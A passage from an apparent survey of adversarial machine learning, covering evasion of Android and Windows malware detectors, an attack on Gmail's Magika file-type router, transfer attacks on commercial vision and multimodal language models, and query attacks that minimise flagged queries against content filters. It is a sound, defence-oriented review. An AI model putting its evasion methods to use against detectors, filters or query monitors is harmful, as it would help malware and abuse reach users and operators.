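A gradient attack may produce a feature vector that no real object has. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a traffic detector whose inputs are the number of bytes, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection. Suppose the original traffic has 1,000 bytes in 10 connections of 100 bytes each. A gradient step that treats the features as independent might change these values to 900 bytes, 12 connections and 90 bytes per connection. No real traffic has those features, because 12 connections of 90 bytes each total 1,080 bytes, not 900.

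In other cases, many different objects match the same feature vector. If a detector records only which permissions an app requests, a torch app and one that steals passwords may get the same vector, so the attacker cannot work out from the vector what code to write.

An attacker who can't follow a gradient back to the object, as with most software, has to search instead. One way is to make random changes to the object and learn which ones help. Another is to look for pieces of real objects that carry roughly the desired features. Either way, the new object's vector will probably differ from the one the gradient attack asked for:

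$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

Here $z$ is the original object, $x$ its vector, $T$ the transformation and $\delta^*$ the change that the gradient attack computed. The side effects, $\eta$, can make the attack more or less likely to succeed, and the attacker generally can't calculate them exactly in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a realistic attack exists only if the domain permits some change to the feature vector that would fool the model. A detector that resisted every permitted change would therefore resist every realistic attack, so gradient-based training could work in principle. But PGD training usually covers changes limited by size rather than by what the domain permits, so only experiments can show whether it also protects against the changes that malware authors make.

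The reverse implication, that a successful attack on the feature vector guarantees a realistic one, needs the stronger assumption that the attacker can give every feature any permitted value. This is nearly true for an attacker who controls an image's pixels, but seldom for one who edits software.

### Evading a hardened Android detector

Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack to meet their conditions and tested it on DREBIN, a linear malware detector whose features record whether an Android app contains particular permissions, web addresses and code components. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

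The attack searches harmless apps for code with features that DREBIN associates with harmlessness. It extracts each piece of code with everything the piece needs to run, chooses pieces by how much each lowers the malware score, and pastes them into the malware. The added code sits behind a condition that is always false, so it never runs and the malware behaves as before. The attack disguises this condition so that analysis tools can't easily tell that the code is dead.

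The researchers also attacked Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack succeeded against both detectors with 100% of the apps it managed to build, excluding those on which the code-analysis software crashed. Sec-SVM did force the attack to add more features, but one transplanted piece of code can add many at once, so counting changed features had made Sec-SVM look more robust than it was. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps.

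Sec-SVM was also worse at detecting ordinary malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN detected 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). Sec-SVM's designers had not trained it on gradient examples, so this experiment does not test adversarial training, but it shows that a defence can make attacks harder, as measured in feature space, without stopping a realistic attacker.

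### Hardening with cheap examples

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples protects models against realistic attacks in text classification, botnet detection (spotting traffic from networks of hijacked computers) and Windows malware detection. For each task, they hardened one copy of a model with unrealistic examples and another with the same number of realistic ones, then measured both copies' accuracy under a realistic attack.

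The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the unrealistic ones they were compared with. The largest gap was for Windows malware, where PGD took 0.002 seconds per example and AIMED, an attack that produces working program files, took 45.3 seconds.

The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack named in the second column. The last column refers to models hardened with that same attack.

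| Task | Realistic attack | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
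| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

TextFooler replaces the words that most affect a classifier's prediction with synonyms, for example changing "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy". DeepWordBug, the unrealistic attack for the text tasks, alters characters and might produce "pKorly executed comedy". Training on these misspellings helped with every text task, but much less than training on synonyms. The results were similar against PWWS, another synonym attack. On film reviews, accuracy under PWWS was 12.22% without hardening, 19.57% after training on misspellings and 27.51% after training on TextFooler's examples.

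For botnet traffic, the realistic attack was FENCE, which follows the gradient but adjusts related features together to keep them consistent. PGD ignores those relationships, and none of its examples satisfied the constraints that the researchers checked. Training on PGD examples still protected all three detectors completely against FENCE.

Retraining a Windows malware detector on PGD examples gave it almost no protection against AIMED, an attack that makes up to ten changes to a program file, uses a genetic algorithm to combine and improve the variants, and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. The researchers also retrained the detector with two versions of MoEvA2, an attack that applies a genetic algorithm to the feature vector. One version ignored the known constraints on the features, and accuracy under AIMED was 75.35%. The other satisfied all of them,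 though its vectors still might not correspond to any real program, and accuracy was 75.75%. Both figures were slightly lower than with no hardening.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained the text models on misspellings for four times as long and raised the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000. Neither change produced a lasting improvement in robustness to the realistic attacks.

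### Direction and distance

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain these results by how closely the unrealistic examples resemble the realistic ones. They compare the directions in which two attacks move the same input by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They compare distances by a measure they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

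The numerator is the distance from the original input $x$ to the adversarial example $\hat{x}$. The denominator is the distance from $x$ to $x^{nn}$, the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. For malware, $x^{nn}$ is the most similar harmless file that the detector classifies correctly. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the input by half its distance from that file.

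The table compares the averages with how much training on unrealistic examples helped. The last column is the gain from training on unrealistic examples divided by the gain from training on realistic ones, calculated from the accuracies above. The malware row refers to PGD.

| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
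| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

Malware clearly differs from the other tasks, as the explanation predicts. Among the other tasks, the two measures poorly predict how much the training helped. The two attacks on offensive tweets agree more closely in direction and distance than the two attacks on Neris, yet the low-compute training achieved only a quarter of the possible gain on tweets and all of it on Neris. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe PGD and FENCE as similarly aggressive, but FENCE moves inputs about four times as far as PGD does on Neris and Virut.

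The cosines for text also come from the model's last internal layer, whereas those for botnet traffic and malware come from the input features. Any two attacks that turn a bad review into a good one may push the last layer in much the same direction, so a high cosine there may mean little.

The malware average of 42.26 also calls for caution. The published standard deviations are 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose average is only 0.02. The two standard deviations were probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files account for much of AIMED's average.

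The features that each attack changed help explain the results more concretely. On Neris, PGD changed every feature it could, mostly by small amounts, while FENCE made large changes to only a few. Both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. The detector apparently relied heavily on this number, and training on either attack's examples corrected that. On malware, PGD slightly changed almost all the modifiable features, while AIMED mostly changed those for imported system functions and byte frequencies and left a large block of others alone. On text, TextFooler's examples were more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so training on DeepWordBug's misspellings probably left gaps.

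### Weak points in the comparison

PGD training succeeded completely only against FENCE, a closely related attack. FENCE follows the detector's gradients, as PGD does, and outputs feature vectors. Dyrmishi and colleagues count it as realistic because its designers guarantee that real traffic could have those features. The result is therefore evidence that PGD training can stop a white-box attacker who obeys extra constraints. It is weaker evidence about an outsider who changes traffic by trial and error.

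The malware test has the opposite weakness. Its detector is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. Trees have no useful gradient, so the researchers trained a neural network on the same data, ran PGD against the network and retrained the forest on the resulting examples. Those examples exploit the network's weaknesses, which the forest may not share. This mismatch can't fully explain the failure, because MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients and its examples didn't help either.

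The hardening method also differed by task. The botnet detectors used adversarial training, the malware detector used adversarial retraining, and the text models used one ordinary pass through the data followed by four passes on adversarial examples. For malware, PGD had a small limit on the size of its changes, and its largest changes were much smaller than AIMED's. The difference in results between botnets and malware may therefore come partly from the training method or the size limit.

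The text experiment does not test gradient-based training, because DeepWordBug needs no gradients. Dyrmishi and colleagues call DeepWordBug unrealistic because a proofreading service caught 87.4% of its successful examples and only 7.31% of TextFooler's. But people who post insults have good reason to misspell them, and the insult still works, so these edits are realistic on a platform that doesn't correct spelling. Hardly anybody has a reason to disguise a film review with synonyms. The text results are better evidence that training against one kind of rewording gives limited protection against another.

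The experiments also tested each hardened model against only one or two attacks. The AIMED-trained malware detector's 95.24% accuracy was measured against AIMED itself, and the two synonym attacks are closely related. The results therefore don't show how well training on realistic attacks would protect a model against a different realistic attack.

The botnet detectors' perfect robustness scores may come with more false alarms. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured ordinary performance by ROC AUC, which shows how well a detector ranks malicious traffic above normal traffic, regardless of where the operator sets the alarm threshold. PGD training barely changed ROC AUC, but a detector could resist every attack by raising more alarms on all traffic, and ROC AUC might not reveal this. The Rbot detector's ROC AUC was only 63.52% with or without PGD training, compared with 50% for random guessing.

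Some figures in the paper conflict. Its discussion of botnets gives improvements of 96% for PGD training and 95.30% for FENCE training, and a later passage gives a robust accuracy of 99.70%, but the results table shows 100% throughout. These differences don't change the conclusion. For text, the paper gives 16.94 points as the largest shortfall from unrealistic training. That is the gap for offensive tweets under PWWS, but the gap under TextFooler is 24.01 points.

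Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples which don't help at a small scale never will, whatever the computing budget. But they tested only a fourfold increase, up to 6,000 examples, while PGD could make about 34 million in the time AIMED takes to make 1,500. The results stayed flat over the tested range, so a late improvement is unlikely for this setup, but one remains possible with a larger size limit or with new examples at each step.

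### Attackers that learn a policy

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested on Android malware whether training on one realistic attack protects against another. Its attack uses a fixed set of code fragments, called gadgets, that earlier researchers had taken from harmless apps. Through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, it learns which gadget to add next and when to submit the app to the detector. The program gains a large reward when the app gets through and loses a point for every gadget it adds and every time the detector catches the app.

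REPLICANT learns a policy, a rule it can apply to malware it was not trained on. It learns the policy on a substitute detector and then attacks the target detector, which returns only the label "benign" or "malicious". This combines a transfer attack with a query attack.

McFadden and colleagues built 42 detectors from seven model designs, three sets of features and two training periods. They tested all 1,764 pairings of substitute and target. With REPLICANT, 78.8% of the malware evaded detection within 20 queries. The rate was 65.2% with the greedy method of Pierazzi and colleagues, guided by the substitute's scores, and 59.4% when the attacker chose gadgets and submission times at random.

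The random attacker used no gradients and did no learning, yet its success rate came within six percentage points of the greedy attacker's. Every attacker had the same gadgets, so much of the danger evidently comes from simply being able to add harmless-looking code. These percentages cover only malware that every detector in the comparison had caught before the attack. The researchers also calculated each gadget's effect on the features in advance and ran the attacks on those calculated features, not on fully rebuilt apps. Pierazzi and colleagues warn that the same insertion can have different side effects in different programs, so success rates with rebuilt apps could differ somewhat.

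McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using white-box versions of REPLICANT and the greedy attack. In each of 15 rounds, they attacked the current detector, added the successful examples to its training data and retrained it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded after hardening, averaged over seven detectors.

| Training examples from | Greedy attack succeeds | REPLICANT succeeds |
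|---|---|---|
| Greedy attack | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT | 16.3% | 9.9% |

The greedy attack and REPLICANT both insert real code and aim to satisfy all four conditions for realism, but detectors trained on the greedy attack remained highly vulnerable to REPLICANT. In the clearest case, the random forest, only 7.8% of greedy attacks succeeded after this training, compared with 77.4% of REPLICANT attacks. A developer who tested it only with the attack used in training would have thought it secure. The Windows detector trained on AIMED might have a similar weakness.

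The likely reason is that REPLICANT's examples are more varied. The greedy method always picks whatever lowers the score most, so it keeps using a small group of gadgets. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns, and the detector trains on all the successful ones. Some failures are still not visible in the averages, as one detector, HCC, remained vulnerable to 51.2% of greedy attacks after training on REPLICANT's examples.

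The training reduced ordinary performance at first. In the first month of testing, the hardened detectors had an average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, of 74.8, compared with 80.4 for the originals. Over three years, the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals, with 29.5 against 26.7, although both scores were poor because the detectors were out of date.

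McFadden and colleagues did not include PGD examples in this comparison, so they did not retest whether training on unrealistic examples works. Their next experiment showed that even realistic training can give only narrow protection. They hardened detectors using half the gadgets, and REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it had the same half but 91.3% of the time when it had the full stock. The gadgets used in training limited the protection, much as the perturbation set $S$ does in a pixel benchmark.

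Routine updates can also undo the protection. When the researchers retrained hardened detectors each month on 400 newly labelled apps, a white-box attack policy's success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Generating new adversarial examples with each update kept the rate at 0.6%, and ordinary performance was almost the same as that of an updated unhardened detector. The attacker kept using a policy learned before the updates, so one who adapted might have done better.

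### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Adversarial training requires the defender to anticipate the attacker's gadgets, whereas a monotone detector is built so that no added feature can lower its malware score.

Suppose a linear malware detector gives an app 3 points for secretly sending text messages, subtracts half a point for each common software library it contains, and flags any app that scores above 0. An attacker who adds seven libraries lowers the malware's score to −0.5, so the detector doesn't flag it. Spammers can use the same method against a word-based filter by adding words that are common in legitimate mail. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek described this "good word" attack in 2005.

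Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, propose a monotone Android detector called MalSets. A neural network turns each feature $s$ of an app into a list of numbers $\phi_1(s), \phi_2(s)$ and so on. For each position in the list, the detector keeps only the largest value found anywhere in the app, and then it adds up these values with weights that can't be negative:

$$f(F) = b + \sum_j w_j \max_{s\in F}\phi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

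Here $F$ is the set of the app's features and $b$ is a constant. If the attacker adds more features $A$, each maximum either stays the same or rises. Because no weight is negative, the score can't fall:

$$f(F\cup A) \ge f(F)$$

An attacker who knows every parameter and can compute every gradient gains nothing from additions. This guarantee holds for additions of any size and doesn't depend on which attacks the developers tried.

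Herzog and colleagues tested five attacks that added up to 100 code fragments to each app, ranging from random insertion to a version of the greedy white-box attack adapted to MalSets. None succeeded, as the mathematics guarantees, so this result mainly checks that the detector works as designed. Its performance when not under attack is the more important test, because earlier monotone detectors lost much of that performance in exchange for robustness. Pierazzi and colleagues report that one such detector for Windows malware had many false positives and an average loss of 13% in detection rate.

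Part of the earlier loss came from fixed vocabularies. A typical detector uses only features selected during training, but 85% of the distinct features in the later years of the Android collection had not appeared in the training year. MalSets runs each feature's name through a general text model, so it can also assign values to names that were absent from the training data. Herzog and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection without attacks and the highest F1 of all the tested detectors under attack.

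A monotone detector still loses some accuracy because harmless features can never lower an app's score. If a legitimate messaging app has all the suspicious features of a piece of malware and differs only in its harmless features, the detector must score it at least as high as the malware. The operator then has to accept either a false alarm or a miss.

The guarantee also covers only attacks that add features. Herzog and colleagues exclude attacks that remove or disguise them, although they acknowledge that such attacks are feasible. If malware authors hide a web address or suspicious function from the feature extractor, the score can fall, as it did when the spammer in the first example wrote out the link in words.

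Pierazzi and colleagues suggest another attack on monotone detectors but leave it for future work. Attackers could start with a harmless app and insert only the malicious code they need. Because the detector is monotone, the new app can't score lower than the harmless one, but its score may still be low enough to pass.

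## Experiments on online services with transfer and query attacks

In the malware and botnet experiments, the researchers ran the detectors themselves. An outsider attacking an online service usually can't download its model, and the operator can close the attacker's account. One of the most detailed tests, on Gmail, was unusual because anyone could download the model.

### Gmail's file-type router

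*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by Milad Nasr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, describes how Gmail scans attachments in stages. A fast check looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, other software identifies the file type and routes the attachment to one or more specialised scanners, such as one for PDFs. Running the most advanced scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive.

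One of these routers is Magika, a neural network that Google also publishes as open-source software. It reads the first, middle and last 512 bytes of a file and classifies the file as one of 113 types. If an attacker makes Magika misclassify a malicious PDF, Gmail may send the file to a scanner that can't recognise PDF malware, so the attacker doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner. Magika's developers had warned that they did not design it to resist attacks.

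Nasr and colleagues sent samples through Gmail and found that a model it used behaved like the published version. The production model had the same parameters at the time, so any outsider could realistically have mounted a white-box attack on this part of Gmail.

Their attack adapts a method that Nasr and others developed earlier for attacking language models. It uses gradients to find the bytes that most affect Magika's output, tries replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. When the researchers did not require the altered file to still open, changing five bytes made Magika misidentify it about 90% of the time. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, so five bytes are a much larger share of its input than of a file of several megabytes.

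The researchers then attacked files in seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word and JavaScript, changing only parts such as comments and metadata so that the files would still work. The attack could eventually fool Magika on all seven formats, and changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases. They confirmed that the malware in their proof-of-concept files still worked, but did not check this exhaustively across formats.

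The number of bytes changed measures how fragile the model is, but it is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Nasr and colleagues point out that malware authors can rewrite a thousand bytes of a comment as easily as ten.

The 90% figure also refers to Magika alone. To test Gmail as a whole, the researchers sent a single malicious PDF, with the Gmail team's permission. Gmail's interface refused files ending in .exe, and it appeared to send files ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output, so the researchers removed the extension. To get past the signature check, they chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed. They also altered it to fool both Magika and older file-type tools. Gmail delivered the file to another account they controlled, and it opened in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On some other systems, the recipient might have to restore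 the extension first.

The test shows that the attack can work end to end, but one file is not enough to estimate a success rate. The write-up also doesn't include a comparison with the original PDF with only its extension removed, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from fooling Magika.

### Keeping the production model private

Google could respond by retraining Magika and keeping the new parameters secret. An attacker would then need a transfer attack. Nasr and colleagues simulated this with substitutes that had the same design as the target but different random starting values and a different order of training data. With 10 bytes changed, examples built on one substitute fooled the target 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had the target's own parameters. But an attacker who trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them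 came close to the 90% rate.

Other ways of making the private model different had similar results. Changing the network's design reduced transfer until the attacker trained a more varied set of substitutes. Reading the 1,536 bytes from secret positions in the file helped the defender more, but an attacker with up to 4,096 substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attacker could reduce the computing needed by sending probe files to narrow down the positions.

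These simulated attackers had Magika's design and training code, and Nasr and colleagues trained the substitutes on 20 million files that resembled Google's own data. An outsider attacking a service that publishes nothing would know much less.

The researchers also tried a form of adversarial training, generating new examples against the published model at each step and training the private model on them. The private model resisted changes up to the size used in training, but attacks that changed more bytes succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 99% to 97% when training covered changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. Gmail scans billions of messages a day, so even the smaller loss would affect many users.

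### A secret key in front of the model

The defence that Gmail eventually deployed scrambles the bytes before they enter the network. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that applies several rounds of substitution and mixing under a secret key. The defence divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16, applies the round to each block, and passes the result to a network trained on bytes scrambled with the same key.

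Identical blocks always produce identical scrambled blocks, so the network can still learn what a PDF looks like. An attacker without the key can't tell how a change to the file will alter the network's input, so gradients from a substitute with a different key are of little use for choosing changes. Adding rounds hides more but also destroys patterns the network uses, and accuracy drops sharply. One round takes less than a microsecond per file.

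Nasr and colleagues tested this against an attacker who knew the design and trained 512 substitutes, each with a different key. Even when it changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of these successes may be ordinary errors, because changing many bytes at random can also fool the network.

The defence is meant only to stop the open-source release from helping people attack Gmail. Someone who obtained the key could still run a white-box attack, and someone who could query the production model enough times might succeed without it. A malware author also isn't limited to 50 bytes. If the key leaked, Google would have to choose a new key and train a new network. The key provides most of the protection against outsiders who have only the open-source version, but a white-box test wouldn't measure that protection because the tester would have the key.

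### Transfer attacks on commercial vision services

Gmail's engineers could tell Nasr and colleagues how the system worked. Researchers who attack another company's service usually have only its answers.

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a large early test on image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They altered each of 200 photographs using 180 combinations of substitute model, training method and attack, producing 36,000 images to send to the services. They did the same for gender recognition.

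Even deciding whether an attack had worked was difficult, because these services return several labels from very large vocabularies, whereas a laboratory classifier gives one label from a fixed list. Amazon's service, for example, correctly labelled a picture of a baseball both "sports", with 91.7% confidence, and "baseball", with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore listed acceptable labels by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the service returned none of these labels above a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon, or 10% for Baidu and Alibaba.

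The table shows the object recognition results. The first two columns of figures are averages over all the settings with one family of substitutes. The second of these gives the share of images for which the service returned the same wrong label as the substitute. The last column gives the results for random noise, which was made without gradients.

| Service | Correct label missing | Substitute's wrong label returned | Correct label missing, random noise |
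|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The averages represent an attacker who picks a method at random. An attacker who chose the single gradient-sign step would do about seven points better. That step also beat PGD by seven points, although PGD is the stronger white-box attack. Mao and colleagues suggest that attacks that exploit more detail of the substitute model depend on features the target doesn't share.

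The random-noise result is harder to reconcile with the idea that transfer attacks exploit weaknesses common to many networks. The researchers randomly added or subtracted 0.1 from every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the substitute, then sent that image to the services. This method had a higher success rate than the average gradient attack on all four services. The changes were about three times the usual 8/255 limit, so some of the services' mistakes probably came from a general difficulty with noisy images. Across all the attacks, success also had a correlation above 0.8 with the overall length of the change.

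As defined, the success rates also count any photographs that a service would have mislabelled without an attack. Mao and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the companies, because they tested only ten kinds of object and chose the acceptable labels themselves.

Of six conclusions from earlier laboratory work tested on these services, one held, two held in part and three failed. The conclusion that simpler attacks transfer better held. Two of the conclusions that failed were that the VGG family of networks makes the best substitutes for every target and that simpler substitute networks work better. Medium-sized networks sometimes beat both smaller and larger ones. An attacker who relied on the laboratory findings would therefore have chosen some of the wrong tools, but could have corrected this by trial and error.

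### Transfer attacks on multimodal models

More recent tests have targeted multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures. Researchers often alter a picture so that the model describes a different one, chosen in advance. They work out the alteration on models they can download, then send the altered picture to the commercial model.

Reported success rates are much higher than in 2022. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% for Claude 4.6 and 76.5% for Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no safer. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using 1,000 image pairs per model.

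But these rates depend heavily on the definition of success. Testers score how closely the model's answer matches the chosen picture, from 0 to 1, and count any score above some threshold as a success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports results on nine versions of commercial models at a strict threshold of 0.9. Its own attack succeeded between 3.3% and 15.0% of the time, and an older attack between 0.3% and 3.1%.

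The 66.7% average must come from a threshold below 0.9. If two-thirds of the answers had scored 0.9 or more, the average match in that study would have been at least 0.6, but it was 0.542. A looser threshold may still be right for attackers who only want a model to overlook what a picture shows, because they don't need it to describe another picture perfectly.

The success rate also depends on the choice of attack. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the new attack succeeded 55.7% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the better of two earlier attacks. An operator who had tried only the earlier attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes the weak transfer of earlier methods to their reliance on the substitute model's final layer, which made the alterations fit that model too closely.

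Newer models don't always do as badly as in the comparison of Claude versions. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered pictures and their captions together and asked models whether the two matched. The small GPT-5 models resisted this better than the small GPT-4.1 models.

Attackers may also try to waste the operator's computing time instead of causing a wrong answer. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) tests pictures designed to make a model give needlessly long answers. GPT-4o produced 22.7% more words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.6% more, than under an earlier attack of the same kind. The test used only 50 pictures, and the comparison with another attack doesn't show how much the pictures would add to an ordinary bill.

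These studies show that images altered using one model can change how a commercial model describes them. But the tasks tested are mostly simple descriptions or comparisons, and an attacker with something to gain would also have to get past whatever else an application does with the answer.

### Query attacks through unknown preprocessing

If a transfer attack fails, the attacker can try a query attack. Services that block content usually return only a verdict, often called a hard label, rather than a score.

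Attackers can still make progress by finding the point where the verdict changes. They start with an input that already gets the verdict they want and move it step by step towards the input they want to send, without letting the verdict change. The first attack of this kind on images needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later versions cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

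Researchers developed most of these attacks on classifiers without preprocessing. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, put an ordinary preprocessing step, such as resizing or compression, in front of the classifier without telling the attacker. In one case, the average length of the change a standard attack needed rose from 3.7 to 28.5. Running the attack longer and tuning it carefully did not solve the problem.

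If a service shrinks a picture from 1,024 pixels a side to 224 by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest, only about one pixel in 21 reaches the classifier. An attacker who spreads changes over the whole picture therefore wastes most of them. Making the same change to 21 times as many pixels multiplies its overall length by the square root of 21, or about 4.6. In the experiment, the length for one attack rose by the same factor, from 3.6 to 16.5.

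An attacker who knows about the resizing can avoid this waste. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a few hundred queries were often enough to identify a common preprocessing step, after which the attack worked about as well as on a classifier without preprocessing. The attacker has to do this only once per service, because the result applies to every picture. Unknown preprocessing is therefore only a modest obstacle to an expert, though it is a serious one to someone who runs published attack code unchanged.

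Adding random noise to every input may be more useful. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which small amounts of noise impeded all the verdict-only attacks of the time. Preprocessing defences have mostly failed against white-box attackers, so a white-box score would understate the protection noise gave against these attacks. An attacker could repeat each query and take the majority verdict, but that would need many more queries.

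### The cost of a flagged query

Researchers usually measure a query attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this misses the main cost. Uploading a harmless holiday photograph costs almost nothing, whereas uploading one that the filter flags as pornography may bring a warning, a restriction or a ban. They propose measuring an attack by

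$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number the filter flags, $c_0$ is the base cost of each query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of each flagged query. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran five existing attacks on an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries fell in the class the attacker was trying to escape, and a real platform would flag these queries.

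Many of the flagged queries come from how attacks locate the boundary where the filter's verdict changes. If 1,000 small steps separate a harmless picture from a forbidden one, a binary search finds the boundary in about ten queries by repeatedly testing the middle and discarding half the range, but the filter flags around half of those queries. Moving one step at a time from the harmless end may take 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last. Taking large steps and then small ones requires at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged. The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same structure, about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall.

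Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to make stealthier versions of existing attacks and tried one on a commercial detector of sexual images. They tested it on 200 pictures, whereas earlier tests on commercial systems had often used only three to five because queries cost money. The table gives the numbers of queries needed to reduce the median change to 32/255, which is visible but leaves the content recognisable. The last row assumes that the attacker replaces an account after seven violations, the point at which Meta's published rules impose a one-day restriction.

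| | Original attack | Quieter attack |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 225 | 311 |
| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Accounts needed | 25 | 12 |

The stealthier attack makes 86 more queries but is flagged 93 fewer times, so it is better for the attacker even if a flag is only about as bad as having to make one more query. Still, a dozen accounts for one picture is a lot for an ordinary spammer, who might try a different picture instead. The attack could be worthwhile if the attacker can post the finished picture many times.

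The account figures are estimates. The detector was a paid service whose customers are expected to send it sexual images, so the researchers did not risk being banned. A social network would also have other defences. The detector was harder to fool than the laboratory models, likely in part because real pictures store colours in whole steps of 1/255, while the published attacks often rely on much finer adjustments.

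Reducing the number of flagged queries takes far more queries in total for some attacks than for others. For attacks that limit the overall length of a change, the quiet versions needed 350 to 1,420 times as many. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises such attacks for giving no weight to unflagged queries, which can lead to millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. It instead proposes attacks that the attacker can adjust to any relative weighting of flagged and unflagged queries.

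### Detecting series of similar queries

A series of queries may look suspicious even when no single query does. A query attack typically sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one picture, which few ordinary users do. A service can keep a compact record of recent inputs and raise an alarm when too many are near copies of each other. Debenedetti and colleagues cite two designs that monitor queries this way, one by Steven Chen and colleagues in 2020 and one by Huiying Li and colleagues in 2022.

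Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against such monitoring. The quieter attacks might do worse against it than the originals, because they replace a few flagged queries with long runs of nearly identical harmless ones. Attackers could spread the queries over many accounts, but a service that compares inputs across all its users might still detect them. Monitoring does not stop a transfer attack that works on the first attempt. However, attackers who train a substitute model on the service's answers need to send many queries, some of which are flagged.

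### Probing a traffic filter

Attackers can sometimes query a model that its operator never meant outsiders to use. Network intrusion detectors have no public interface, but *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can still learn the decisions of a detector that drops malicious traffic. If a computer behind the detector replies, the traffic got through.

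The NetMasquerade attack targets detectors that classify traffic by packet sizes and the delays between packets, without reading the contents. It first trains a network similar to a language model on public recordings of normal traffic to fill in missing sizes and delays with typical values. A second program is trained by reinforcement learning to choose which parts of a malicious flow to replace. It gets a reward when the traffic passes the detector and penalties for changing too much or weakening the attack.

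NetMasquerade evaded six detectors in more than 96.65% of attempts across 80 scenarios, using at most ten modification steps. Some of the detectors had strongly resisted earlier attacks, and one had a mathematical guarantee of robustness, though such guarantees cover only a specified set of changes.

The six targets appear to have been replicas, since Liu and colleagues describe them as existing detection methods and not as the live defences of a particular organisation. The threat model also favours the attacker by assuming that the detector drops or slows suspicious traffic but doesn't block the sender, because many legitimate users may share one internet address. A failed probe therefore sets the attacker back very little, and the probes don't need to carry the harmful content. Blocking senders would make each failure a bigger setback, though an attacker with a network of hijacked computers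 could use other addresses.

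## Experiments on cars and cameras

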